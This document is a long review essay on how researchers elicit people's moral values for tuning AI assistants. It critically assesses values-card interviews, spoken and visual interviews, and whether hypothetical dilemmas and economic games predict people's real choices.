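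Blair and colleagues tested only the reward model's labels. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, they say they did not use the model to train agents. Errors are likely to matter more in training than in a test, because an agent searches for whatever scores well, including behaviour that the reward model wrongly labels respectful. The researchers suggest alternating between dialogue and training, so that a person can correct the faults of the actual agent. Training would also require querying a language model repeatedly, which is expensive. The language model could instead write the reward function as a short program, though this would be less flexible.

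### Interviews that end in a values card

IRDA starts with a word such as "respectful" and has the person explain what they mean by it. Moral Graph Elicitation, from the 2024 paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, starts with a difficult question someone might ask ChatGPT and has the person say what the reply should take into account. GPT-4 conducts the interview and tries to identify the value behind the person's opinion.

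The paper breaks values down into attentional policies, which are criteria a person attends to when making a choice. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might check whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough for a proper talk. Only the second would count towards a value, since the first is merely a means. A value is a set of such criteria that people often use together in a certain kind of choice.

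At the end of the interview, GPT-4 writes a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of these criteria. This makes vague words more precise. Honesty, for example, becomes several cards. One covers doubts about the evidence for a claim, another how a listener might misunderstand the claim, and a third whether the words feel true to the speaker.

People rarely describe their values in this form, so the interviewer usually asks what they pay attention to when they make similar choices themselves. If they give a rule or a slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If they get stuck, it can ask for a story from their own life or about someone they admire.

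In 2023, 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, tried the process. They could choose among three questions, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Nearly all of them (97%) arrived at a card. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, a report by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. The Institute notes that they were judging only the process, since nobody had used a model tuned on the results, and it expects satisfaction to fall once such a model exists.

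The 97% is a completion rate, and a completed card can still be wrong. In one interview that the paper prints in full, a participant begins by calling abortion murder, but says much more when asked about her own life. She recalls a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She says she was scared, focused on herself and didn't fully consider the outcome, and that she now looks to the Bible for guidance.

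GPT-4 then offers her a card called "Religious Adherence", which says that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepts it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 tells her that the card is about ChatGPT's conversations with her. She repeats that it should apply "only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanks her and ends the interview without changing the card.

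So the card omits a condition that she stated three times. The assurance was also misleading, because the institute was collecting values for a single model that would serve everyone. The card also leaves out her fear and her concern for other people's feelings, but it lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", words she never used.

The odd wording may come from the way the system removed duplicates. When an interview produced a card, the system looked for a similar one from an earlier participant and, if it found one, showed that card instead. As a result, 500 people ended up with 85 distinct values. The paper reports that 95% of participants felt the card they shared with others represented them well. But people often recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit many others, so this is weak evidence that the card captured what was particular to them.

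The paper offers a way to distinguish moral learning from mere persuasion. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for example because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one. A father who wants to instil discipline may come to see that he really wanted his son to feel a sense of achievement, and that sparking the boy's curiosity is a better way to give him that. If he simply started to care more about family harmony, that would count as a shift in focus under the paper's definition.

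This standard might also help with the salesman, but participants didn't apply it to their own changes of mind. They read three stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories, with instructions to make the changes look like gains in wisdom. The paper acknowledges that a convincing story may sway readers, and that nobody yet knows by how much.

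### What its authors built next

The 2024 paper left training to future work but reported that a model was already being fine-tuned on a larger set of values. *Wise AI*, a grant proposal by Klingefjord, who co-wrote the paper, proposed fine-tuning an open model on synthetic data and having crowd workers evaluate it. The project was to take four to six months and produce a model, a dataset and an academic paper. Its final report contains no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

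The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, in 2024. The developers collected and generated harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory questions. For each one, a language model identified what deserved attention in the user's situation and wrote a reply that took it into account. The finished model tags parts of its replies with the consideration that supposedly inspired them. For example, a user who asks about forbidden thrills may get a sentence on extreme sports tagged with the feeling of being fully alive. The tags show users which considerations are meant to guide a reply, but they don't prove that those considerations produced the text.

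WiseLLama uses attentional policies but not the participants' cards, because all its training conversations were synthetic. It therefore can't show whether a model trained on a person's card would behave as that person wants. It has no accompanying paper, and its developers warn that synthetic data may not match real ethical considerations.

The Meaning Alignment Institute has since broadened its aims. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announces a programme with more than 30 researchers to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value. The accompanying position paper, *Full-Stack Alignment*, calls for "thick models of value", which have enough structure to separate lasting values from passing preferences. The values card was an early attempt at such a model, and the interview above shows how much of what a person means can be lost in making one.

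### When the reason doesn't match the choice

Reflection can also leave a person with a reason that doesn't fit her choice. The woman might accept the insurer's offer and then explain how much her privacy means to her. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues study such conflicts in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, using a 2020 survey on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 explained at least one choice in writing. Annotators marked the values in these explanations, and the researchers used the five most common.

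To estimate values from points alone, they began with a table showing which values each policy serves. A policy counts as serving a value if at least 20 explanations, from all participants together, linked the two. The score of a value $v$ is then

$$S_v = \sum_o m_{vo}\,c_o$$

where $c_o$ is the number of points a person gave to policy $o$, and $m_{vo}$ is 1 if the policy serves the value and 0 if it doesn't.

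A resident might give 60 points to letting residents organise their own energy and 40 to leaving it to the market. She explains only the 60 points, saying that residents should decide for themselves.

| Value | Score from points alone | Score after using her explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 100 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 60 | 60 |
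| Self-determination | 60 | 60, ranked first |

She mentioned self-determination, but three values she didn't mention scored higher. The method treats this as a conflict and assumes the table was wrong about her, so it stops counting her 60 points towards those three. Self-determination now ties with nature and ranks first because she mentioned it. Nature ranks second, even though she never mentioned it, because other people linked it to the same policy.

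Giving priority to explanations follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when you deliberate. If a value influenced a choice, it should then appear in the explanation. Economists who trust costly choices would give priority to the choice instead, and conclude from the woman's acceptance of €8 that she doesn't value her privacy very much. Scheffler's idea works best for people who deliberate before choosing, and less well for those who go by "vibes" and find a reason later, or who leave out a reason because it seems too obvious to write down. The researchers mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices rest on intuition, but set it aside because they are interested in deliberation.

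To test the rankings, two evaluators read participants' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the full method, which also compares a person's explanations for different policies, matched their judgments 2.64 times as well as points alone. But points alone were a weak baseline. All six policies served cost-effectiveness, so rankings based only on points put it first or joint first for everyone, whatever they chose. Explanations alone did nearly as well as the full method, which suggests that the points added little.

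The evaluators are also an unreliable standard. They agreed on only 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons that both judged. They had read the same explanations that the method used, so a method that relies on explanations had a good chance of matching their judgments. The participants never said whether their rankings were right.

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues propose to resolve conflicts by asking the person. An agent would first check its interpretation of the explanation with the person, because language models often make mistakes when identifying values in text. The person could correct any misreading. If there was none, they could think again, and then change the choice or add another reason. In the insurer's case, the woman might withdraw her consent, or explain that she wants privacy from people she knows but doesn't mind what a company's computer counts.

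Not everyone will have time for this, so the agent should start with the people whose two rankings, one from points and one from explanations, differ most. The researchers measure this difference by adding 2 for each pair of values that the rankings put in opposite orders and 1 for each pair that is tied in only one of them. With five values, the maximum is 20, and the average in the survey was 8.

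The researchers could only simulate asking people, because the survey was already over. Whenever the agent chose a person to ask, the program looked up the annotators' labels for that person's explanations and used them to train the language model further. Choosing people this way was no better than choosing them at random. The method tended to pick people who had written little. If a resident's explanations mention none of the five values, all ten pairs of values are tied in the ranking based on her explanations. If the ranking based on her points has no ties, the distance between the two rankings is 10, which is above average even though she has not contradicted herself. She would need to give some reasons before the agent could usefully ask whether it had understood them.

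## What voice and images add to an interview about values

In the Dutch energy survey, more than a third of the participants didn't explain any of their choices. Typing out reasons takes effort, and most people talk much faster than they type, so a spoken interview might get more reasons from the same person in the same time. Pictures might help when someone would recognise what they want but can't describe it.

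None of the studies reviewed here has shown that adding voice or images to an interview produces a more accurate record of a person's moral values. Researchers have mostly measured how much people say, how tired they get and how many finish. These results still matter, because an interview that people abandon provides little or no data for tuning a model.

### Speaking and typing

The most direct comparison of speaking and typing comes from research on political opinion. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had language models interview people in Germany about migration policy. They randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak, type, or choose between the two. The main analysis covers the 571 who finished and whose interviews the researchers could match to their survey answers.

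| | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Words per person, average | 609 | 300 |
| Words per person, median | 556 | 222 |
| Words per minute, average | 53 | 21 |
| Length of interview, average | 8.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Words per sentence, average | 18 | 29 |
| Words per sentence, median | 17 | 19 |
| Had no trouble giving answers | 56% | 79% |

The median speaker produced two and a half times as many words as the median typist. Wuttke and colleagues describe the typed answers as denser and more effortful, but median sentence lengths were close in the two groups and give this little support. Typed sentences were longer on average because a few unusual typists raised the figure.

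Some of the gap in word count may come from dropout, which was highest among people who had to speak. Those who stayed probably found talking to a machine easier than most people do. The figures also include people who chose their own mode. More words don't necessarily mean more reasons, since across both modes about half of what people said was claims and judgements without reasons.

Typing had a clearer drawback, which was fatigue. After about the tenth exchange, typed answers grew steadily shorter, much more so than spoken ones. This is a problem for any method that leaves its hardest questions until last, as IRDA does. The choice of interviewer model also matters. In a pre-test, GPT-5 asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews ran far too long, and the researchers went back to GPT-4o for the typed version.

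Most people who could choose between speaking and typing chose to type. Asked which format they would want next time, many preferred an ordinary questionnaire to either kind of interview, although they had rated the interview at least as highly on most points. This preference was strongest among those who had typed. People who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the interview, while those who had been made to speak were less keen on it.

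An earlier study, *Modular AI agents for transportation surveys and interviews* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), also suggests that voice works best as an option. The researchers asked residents of a Canadian town about new lighting at a pedestrian crossing. About 20% of participants used voice when they could also type. Of the 117 people who started with the AI agent, 67% finished, compared with 38% of the 29 who got a web form. The samples are small, and the agent differed from the form in much more than voice.

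The two versions in the German study also used different models, and only the spoken one let people interrupt, so the study can't show what speech alone contributes. For the woman with the mail assistant, the choice between speaking and typing may depend on where she is. She might happily talk about her health at home, but she would have to type in an open-plan office.

### From speech to transcript

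A voice carries information that text leaves out. The woman might say "my manager can know, I suppose" in a tone that means the opposite. Many voice interviewers lose the tone because they transcribe speech and pass only the text to a language model. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) review the weaknesses of such systems and cite tests in which good software got about 5% of English words wrong, but about 11% when transcribing live. In a 600-word interview, that would be roughly 30 errors, or 65 with live transcription. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer.

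Tirumala and colleagues, three of whom work at the company VKL Research, are more optimistic about surveys with fixed answers, since the software can check its transcription against a list. There is no such list for an open answer about privacy. Researchers can use a recording to correct the transcript afterwards, but by then the interviewer may have based its next question on a transcription error.

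Newer models can process speech directly, and the German study used one for its spoken interviews, but the researchers kept only the transcripts. The recordings of the role-playing game about privacy also ended up as written tables. In both cases, speaking could affect the record only by changing which words people used.

People's voices also change with the listener. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, interviewed American homeowners about buying windows and doors. Some talked to an AI interviewer, some talked to a professional human interviewer, and others recorded answers to fixed questions with no follow-up. Software that estimates emotion from sound rated those who spoke to a human as more positive, energetic and assertive. The average energy rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.52 with a human and 0.36 with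 the AI.

People sounded no more engaged when talking with the AI than when answering fixed questions alone, so a spoken interview with a machine may not bring the emotional openness that people associate with conversation. The comparison with human interviewers is less reliable, because Deng and colleagues recruited the group interviewed by humans separately, and it includes only people who kept an appointment for a live call.

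### Do richer interviews predict better?

The same study tested whether follow-up questions produce a more useful record. All three groups spoke their answers, so the study compared ways of asking questions, not speech with text.

| | AI interviewer | Fixed questions | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Time each person spoke, average | 8.1 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 11.3 minutes |
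| Words per person, average | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Different customer needs found in 24 interviews | 112 | 76 | 109 |
| Cost per interview | $33 | $33 | $163 |

A need here is a benefit the customer wants, such as lower energy bills. The AI interviewer found about as many needs per interview as the professionals, at a fifth of the cost. It also covered more topics than the fixed questions, even after the researchers accounted for the longer answers.

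They then built a "digital twin" of each person in the two larger groups, a language model that receives the person's record and answers as that person would. Each twin predicted how the person had rated two mailed advertisements and two commercials on scales from 1 to 5. None of the interviews had discussed these advertisements.

Twins built from the AI interviews and twins built from the fixed questions were both off by 1.03 points on average, and they were equally good at predicting how people ranked marketing claims. Twins built only from demographic facts were off by about 1.09 points, so the rest of the record reduced the error by about 0.06 of a point. Even this small gain may not come from the interviews, because the fuller record also included questionnaire answers on traits such as price consciousness.

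Telling a twin how the person it was modelled on had reacted to the other advertisement of the same kind helped more, reducing the average error to 0.85. The researchers suggest that interviews collect considered accounts of past decisions, whereas people react to advertisements quickly. Consistent with this, the twins' explanations were more analytical than people's own.

Interviews about values may give better results than this. An interview about privacy could cover the same situations an assistant will face, whereas a conversation about replacing windows reveals little about whether a person will like a commercial. But the study shows that an interviewer can draw out many more facts about people without improving a model's predictions about them.

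Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) found something similar for taste in photographs, despite their paper's title, *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. They then answered 35 questions in a typed chat about the pictures they like, how pictures affect them, and their tastes in general.

Two language-model agents ran the interview. After each answer, one agent summarised the findings so far, proposed hypotheses about the person's taste and noted what was still missing. The other used these notes to write the next question. Another part of the system then examined photographs it had misjudged and used the interview to propose features, such as "shows a quiet everyday moment", that might explain the errors. A language model scored every photograph on each feature, and a statistical model combined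 those scores with the prediction of a neural network trained on the person's ratings.

Five other participants competed with the AI systems to predict each person's ratings of 45 held-out photographs, after seeing that person's other 255 ratings and a summary of the interview. On average they did worse than every AI system tested, partly because their guesses were biased towards their own taste. The full system beat the best of the five for 22 of the 30 people, but so did the neural network on its own, which had no access to the interview.

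| Basis for the prediction | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.561 |
| Full system without the interview | 0.552 |
| Full system with the interview | 0.549 |

The interview therefore reduced the error by 0.003 of a point. Abe and colleagues call the interview crucial because the full system was significantly better than the neural network only when it included the interview. This is weak support, since the full system's error was nearly the same with and without it. Of the nine other versions they tried, eight did slightly better without the interview, and the ninth did equally well either way.

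The system's predictions were also closer to people's original ratings than the ratings the same people gave more than two weeks later. The researchers suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than the person's future self can. A simpler explanation is that people's ratings vary from day to day, while the model's predictions don't. Suppose someone rates a photograph 3, 3.5 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the day. Two of her ratings will differ by 0.44 on average, while a model that always predicts 3.5 will be off by an average of only 0.33.

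Taste in pictures is also easier for a model to learn than moral values. A person can judge a photograph in seconds from the picture alone, and her judgment affects nobody else, so each participant could supply 255 ratings for training. The woman couldn't make that many careful decisions about who may learn what about her health, and each would depend on facts that a picture doesn't show. An interview might contribute more than it did here when there are fewer examples, but this study can't show whether it would.

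### Pictures, sketches and sliders

Pictures can also make a question more precise. In 2024, Yu and colleagues used AI-generated images of weather in a survey about how students travel. The agent might ask someone who normally cycles whether they would still do so in moderate rain, and show a street in that rain. People differ on what "moderate rain" means, and the picture shows them all the same rain. But the researchers didn't ask the same questions without pictures, so nobody knows whether the images changed any answers.

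For moral questions, a picture may specify too many details. An illustrator who draws the woman's manager has to choose a face, an age and an expression. If the manager looks kind, the woman may approve a message that she would otherwise block. A written scenario lets her imagine her actual manager, which is better if the assistant is going to write to that person.

Other displays let people respond by changing what they see. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces small working programs, such as a planner, and marks the design decisions it had to guess. It may show a rough sketch before the finished version, offer alternatives to a list or chart, or leave an empty slot for the user to fill. Twelve people used it for three tasks each. They acted on 139 of the 330 marks they saw. For 63% of the preferences they later rated, they said the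 preference had occurred to them only because they saw the mark.

These preferences were about layout, and people can't always tell where an idea came from. Still, the figure fits Slovic's idea of constructed preferences, and it means the designer's choice of what to mark affects what gets recorded. People acted on half of the prominent marks but only 37% of the discreet ones. If an assistant highlighted its questions about health and made those about contacts less visible, it would probably learn more about health, whichever mattered more to the user.

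Participants also said that a rough sketch felt easier to change than a polished screen. People might likewise correct a values card more readily if it were a draft with visible gaps than if it had a neat title and summary. Participants found marks useful even when they didn't act on them, sometimes because seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked what they had. If only clicks were recorded, these people would look the same as people who never noticed the alternative.

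Kim and colleagues also describe earlier systems that give people a slider to adjust a result without writing a new request. Sliders are quick to use, but someone has to choose each one's scale in advance. A slider from "share nothing" to "share everything" has no correct position for a woman who tells her sister everything and her manager nothing. She would need a slider for each person, and perhaps for each subject, so it would be easier to explain her preferences in a sentence.

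Images can also show people what a model has inferred about them. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants saw their values as a graph and as a radar chart, which plots each value as a distance from the centre. They also rated answers from several AI personas before learning how each was made. One was based on the participant's own chats, another was designed to be the participant's opposite, and a third was random. Rating the answers blind is a better check than asking whether a portrait feels right, because a participant who likes the random persona's answers just as much hasn't recognised herself in the persona based on her chats.

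## Whether simulated choices match choices with real consequences

Designers who elicit values through scenarios assume that what people do in an imagined situation shows what they value. If so, people should do roughly the same thing when the consequences are real. Economists who use games think a choice shows what people value only if the chooser gives something up. In that case, people should act differently when no money is at stake, and how they play for money should predict how they treat others outside the game.

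### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave each participant £20 and told them that a person in another room was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could pay part of £1 to weaken it or the full £1 to cancel it. The experimenters then multiplied any money left by a random number of up to ten, so someone who paid nothing might go home with £200. The participants had met the other person and felt a mild shock themselves. They watched each shock on a video that they believed was live but was actually a recording.

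These 20 people kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who read a short description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. Most people seem not to expect this difference. Of 88 others the researchers asked, 74% thought participants would do less harm if the money and shocks were real.

Economists call the gap between hypothetical choices and choices with real consequences "hypothetical bias". Typically, people say they would pay more for a good cause than they actually pay when asked for the money.

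Part of this gap may come from the form of the question. The people who read the description chose between spending their £20 to stop all the shocks and keeping the money. Their average and spread are what you would get if two of the 26 kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. People in the laboratory could instead compromise, for example by paying 40p each time.

The researchers then tried three more imagined versions with new participants. One gave a longer description, and another took people through all 20 decisions on a screen. In the most realistic version, participants met the other person and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money as the versions became more realistic, and in the most realistic one they kept almost the same amount as people did with real money.

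The short description, which resembles most written dilemmas, gave a badly wrong picture of what people did. But people who imagined everything in the laboratory, with no money at stake, kept about as much as those with real money at stake. The detail seems to have mattered more than the stakes. However, only 15 people took part in the most realistic version, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of £3 in either direction.

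### Dilemmas in virtual reality

Virtual reality can add detail to situations that nobody could stage, such as a fatal accident. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) compared a written version with a virtual one in *Virtual Morality*. Of those who read the dilemma, 10% said they would push the man, and the same share called pushing him acceptable. In virtual reality, 63% pushed him. The reported statistics correspond to 3 out of 30 people and 19 out of 30. With groups this small, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

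Patil and colleagues found a similar shift in 2014. According to the review *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, their participants were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than in text, and showed more bodily arousal.

Pushing a computer-generated man harms nobody, so these experiments compare two simulations. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, nevertheless treats results like these as evidence of a gap between moral judgement and actual moral behaviour. In the footbridge case, the results of the two simulations differ by 53 points, so at most one can match what people would do on a real bridge. Some participants may have wanted to see what would happen, like the player in the role-playing game who gave away an email address.

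The setting of a written dilemma can also affect people's judgements. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, put a dilemma with the structure of a trolley problem in a more familiar context. The role of the person making the decision had affected people's judgements in the trolley version, but this effect reversed in the familiar version.

### Averages and individuals

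FeldmanHall and colleagues compared separate groups, so they could measure a shift in the average but not whether a person's imagined choice predicts her real one. These are different findings, though people often treat them as the same. The invented figures below show how much they can differ. Four people say how much of €10 they would give to a stranger, and then give real money.

| | Says she would give | Gives, case A | Gives, case B |
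|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | €2 | €1 | €4 |
| Beth | €4 | €2 | €8 |
| Carla | €6 | €3 | €2 |
| Dina | €8 | €4 | €6 |
| Average | €5 | €2.50 | €5 |

In case A, everyone gives half of what she said she would. The answers are badly biased, but a developer who knows about the bias can halve them and predict each gift exactly. In case B, the average answer matches the average gift, but answers and gifts are uncorrelated, so Carla's answer doesn't help predict what she will give. Case B is better for a survey of public generosity, but case A is far better for tuning a model to one person. To find out which case holds, researchers have to observe the same people in both conditions.

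### Five mice or one

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared 192 students' answers to written dilemmas with their choices in a dilemma presented as real. The students first rated how appropriate it was to harm one person to save more in ten written dilemmas. One to two weeks later, each came to a laboratory where two cages were wired to a shock machine. Five mice in one cage would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

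Sixteen per cent did not act to spare the five mice, compared with 34% of 83 other students who only imagined the situation. The real situation made people more willing to harm one mouse to spare several, whereas real money had made FeldmanHall's participants more selfish. A designer therefore can't correct hypothetical answers with the same adjustment for every kind of choice.

The ratings of written dilemmas predicted who would press the imaginary button (odds ratio 2.14) but did not significantly predict who would press the real one (odds ratio 1.35). An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the ratings had no predictive value. 84% of students pressed the real button, and someone one unit higher on the scale would press it with a probability of about 88%. For the imaginary button, the same difference in ratings corresponds to an increase from 66% to about 81%.

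Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas are poor predictors of behaviour. Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point but replied that the study was far too small for that test. Calculated from the reported statistics, the margin of error for the real button is roughly 0.7 to 2.7. That includes 2.14, so the ratings may have predicted real choices just as well as imaginary ones.

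Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data using the difference between each student's rating for harming the single victim and their rating for refusing to. This raised the odds ratio for the real button to 1.56, still just short of significance. Bostyn and Roets doubt that subtracting the ratings makes sense, because under the leading theory they measure separate processes.

It is also hard to predict who will press a button when 84% of people press it. The situation wasn't fully real to the students, who on average thought there was a 55% chance that no mouse would get a shock, though most were still very uncomfortable.

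Bostyn's group later ran the experiment with human victims and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people in two studies decided whether to let two volunteers receive a painful shock or give it to a third instead. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict behaviour, moderately according to the paper, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

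After watching the volunteers receive the first shocks, everyone faced the choice again, and about a third switched. Most of them explained that they wanted to share the pain more equally. Bostyn writes that a person's first decision did not predict the second. That is possible even though two-thirds repeated their choice. For example, if about four in five people chose the more popular option in each round, regardless of their earlier choice, about two-thirds would make the same choice twice by chance. The stakes were equally real in both rounds, but a record of either choice alone would have missed this concern for fairness.

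Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, retested 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. In the new dilemmas, bags of money replaced the people on the tracks, and each bag stood for a $1 bonus that another participant might lose. The earlier answers significantly predicted the new choices, but the link may have been weak, because the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting one that explained only 2% of the variation. The two tasks also looked alike, which probably made the earlier answers more predictive.

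On balance, the evidence points to a weak but real connection between what individuals say they would do in dilemmas and what they do. It can't fully answer the economists, because the people choosing had nothing to lose in any of these three experiments, and the consequences fell on the mice, the volunteers and the owners of the bonuses. It is also unclear which value the choices express. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises the habit of classifying every decision to act as utilitarian and every decision to do nothing as respect for duty. A student who left the mice alone, for example, may have frozen rather than acted out of duty.

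### From games to helping

FeldmanHall's task is close to a dictator game in which the dictator's money buys relief from the recipient's pain. If the result carries over to ordinary dictator games, asking people how they would play is likely to overstate their generosity, at least when they only read a short description. That is a reason to pay players, but payment helps us learn someone's values only if how she plays is related to how she treats people elsewhere.

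Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested whether people's choices in games match their behaviour outside them. In London, 363 people came to a laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day, they played seven dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games, one of which counted for real money. After the last session, they received £30 in notes and coins and went outside, where a research assistant made one of five requests.

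| Request | People | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

The researchers calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and responses to these requests. Only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The games predicted people's reports of their past behaviour only slightly better, with no correlation above 0.2. Most of the correlations between one game and another were significant, so players were fairly consistent within the laboratory, but their decisions there were almost no help in predicting who would carry the boxes.

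The study is good evidence against a strong link between games and everyday helping, but it couldn't have detected a weak one. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. The version Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez published in 2019, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, also reviews earlier studies, in which about 40% of the correlations were significant and the average was 0.14. Detecting a correlation of that size reliably takes about 400 people. A correlation of 0.14 is also too small to help much in predicting what an individual will do. If you bet that the more generous of two people in the game will also be more generous outside it, you'll be right about 54% of the time. The true correlation may be even lower, since journals tend to prefer positive results.

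Still, a single request is a poor measure of anyone's generosity. Only six people refused to carry the boxes, and one of them may have had a bad back. Random influences like this make a correlation look weaker than it is:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{game}} \, R_{\text{act}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{game}}$ is the correlation between the same people's choices in two plays of the same game, and $R_{\text{act}}$ is the correlation between their responses to two everyday requests. If these were 0.5 and 0.2, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.14. The study measured neither figure, so people's play might be more closely related to their general helpfulness than the results suggest. To find out, researchers would have to watch the same people respond to many requests.

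The games and the requests both had real consequences, but they also differed in how people made their choices. Players decide anonymously at a computer, with explicit rules and payoffs, while the person with the boxes stands in front of them. If these differences explain the weak results, a developer would learn more about the woman with the mail assistant from a realistic simulation of her inbox than from a dictator game, even if only the game paid her.

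### When people fall short of their values

A real choice may misrepresent a person's values, though this section has so far treated it as the correct answer. Suppose the woman says she would never sell a colleague's phone number, but a month later, when she is short of money, she accepts €25 for one. An economist would revise her value record to match the sale, but she may be ashamed of it and want an assistant that would have refused. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement weakness of will. If FeldmanHall's participants kept the money out of weakness, the people who only read a description may have given the better account of what both groups believed was right.

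In their response to the mouse study, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that hypothetical dilemmas are worth studying even if they don't predict behaviour, because most people will never face such a choice but do judge those who have to. People who use an AI assistant are partly in that position, because the assistant acts and they judge what it did.

The mouse study somewhat supports the idea that people hold values they don't always act on. Students' ratings of harming one to save many didn't detectably predict whether they pressed the button in the laboratory. But those who had approved of it felt less doubt and discomfort there, as you would expect if they judged their own conduct by the views they had stated.

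Weakness of will can't explain every gap, though. More students spared the five mice when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, and it is hard to see what temptation they gave in to. Bostyn and colleagues mention that a wish to appear virtuous may influence hypothetical answers more than real choices. People may also state a principle without considering what they would give up for it. If the woman says that her privacy matters more than money, and so the assistant turns down the insurer's discount of €8 a month, she may decide after a year that she would rather have had the €96, which would mean that the value she stated was mistaken. To tell a lapse from a change of mind, the assistant could ask her whether to follow her stated value or her later preference, much as Liscio, Siebert and colleagues proposed for choices that conflict with people's reasons.

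The assistant still may not follow her decision, because models can also answer one way when a situation is described to them and act differently in a real one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a language model's answers are unlikely to reflect how an agent built on the same model behaves. A test scenario states the relevant facts in a few lines and lists the options, whereas an agent has to pick those facts out of emails, chats and files, and can act through many tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary.

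### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments compared a short question, a detailed simulation and a paid game as predictors of the same people's choices in ordinary life. One that did might use several hundred people who already have a mail assistant:

1. Each participant answers short questions about sharing personal data, works through a realistic simulated inbox and plays a game in which selling data earns real money. The order is random, and the options and prices are the same throughout.
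2. Over the next few months, the assistant passes on several genuine offers for the participant's data. The buyers pay and receive the data, so nobody has to deceive anyone. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, raised deception as a problem with the mouse study.
3. The researchers check how far each method over- or underestimates the average price people accept. Separately, they check how well it predicts which offers each person accepts, compared with how consistently that person responds when an offer is repeated.
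4. Participants see any decisions that conflict with their earlier answers, and say which ones a model should copy.

If the paid game predicted individual decisions best and participants stood by those decisions, the economists would be right. If an unpaid simulation predicted decisions equally well, that would support the designers. If participants regularly disowned their decisions to sell, the argument from weakness of will would apply, and a developer would have reason to prefer participants' stated answers even where those answers predicted behaviour badly.

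## Whether values stay stable, and whether elicitation changes them

People sometimes respond differently to the same offer made twice, which gives sceptics a strong argument against value elicitation. Suppose the woman with the mail assistant tells one interviewer that the insurer can have her step count, and a week later tells another that it can't, though nothing has happened in between. An assistant tuned on her first answer would then follow what she happened to say in that session rather than her values.

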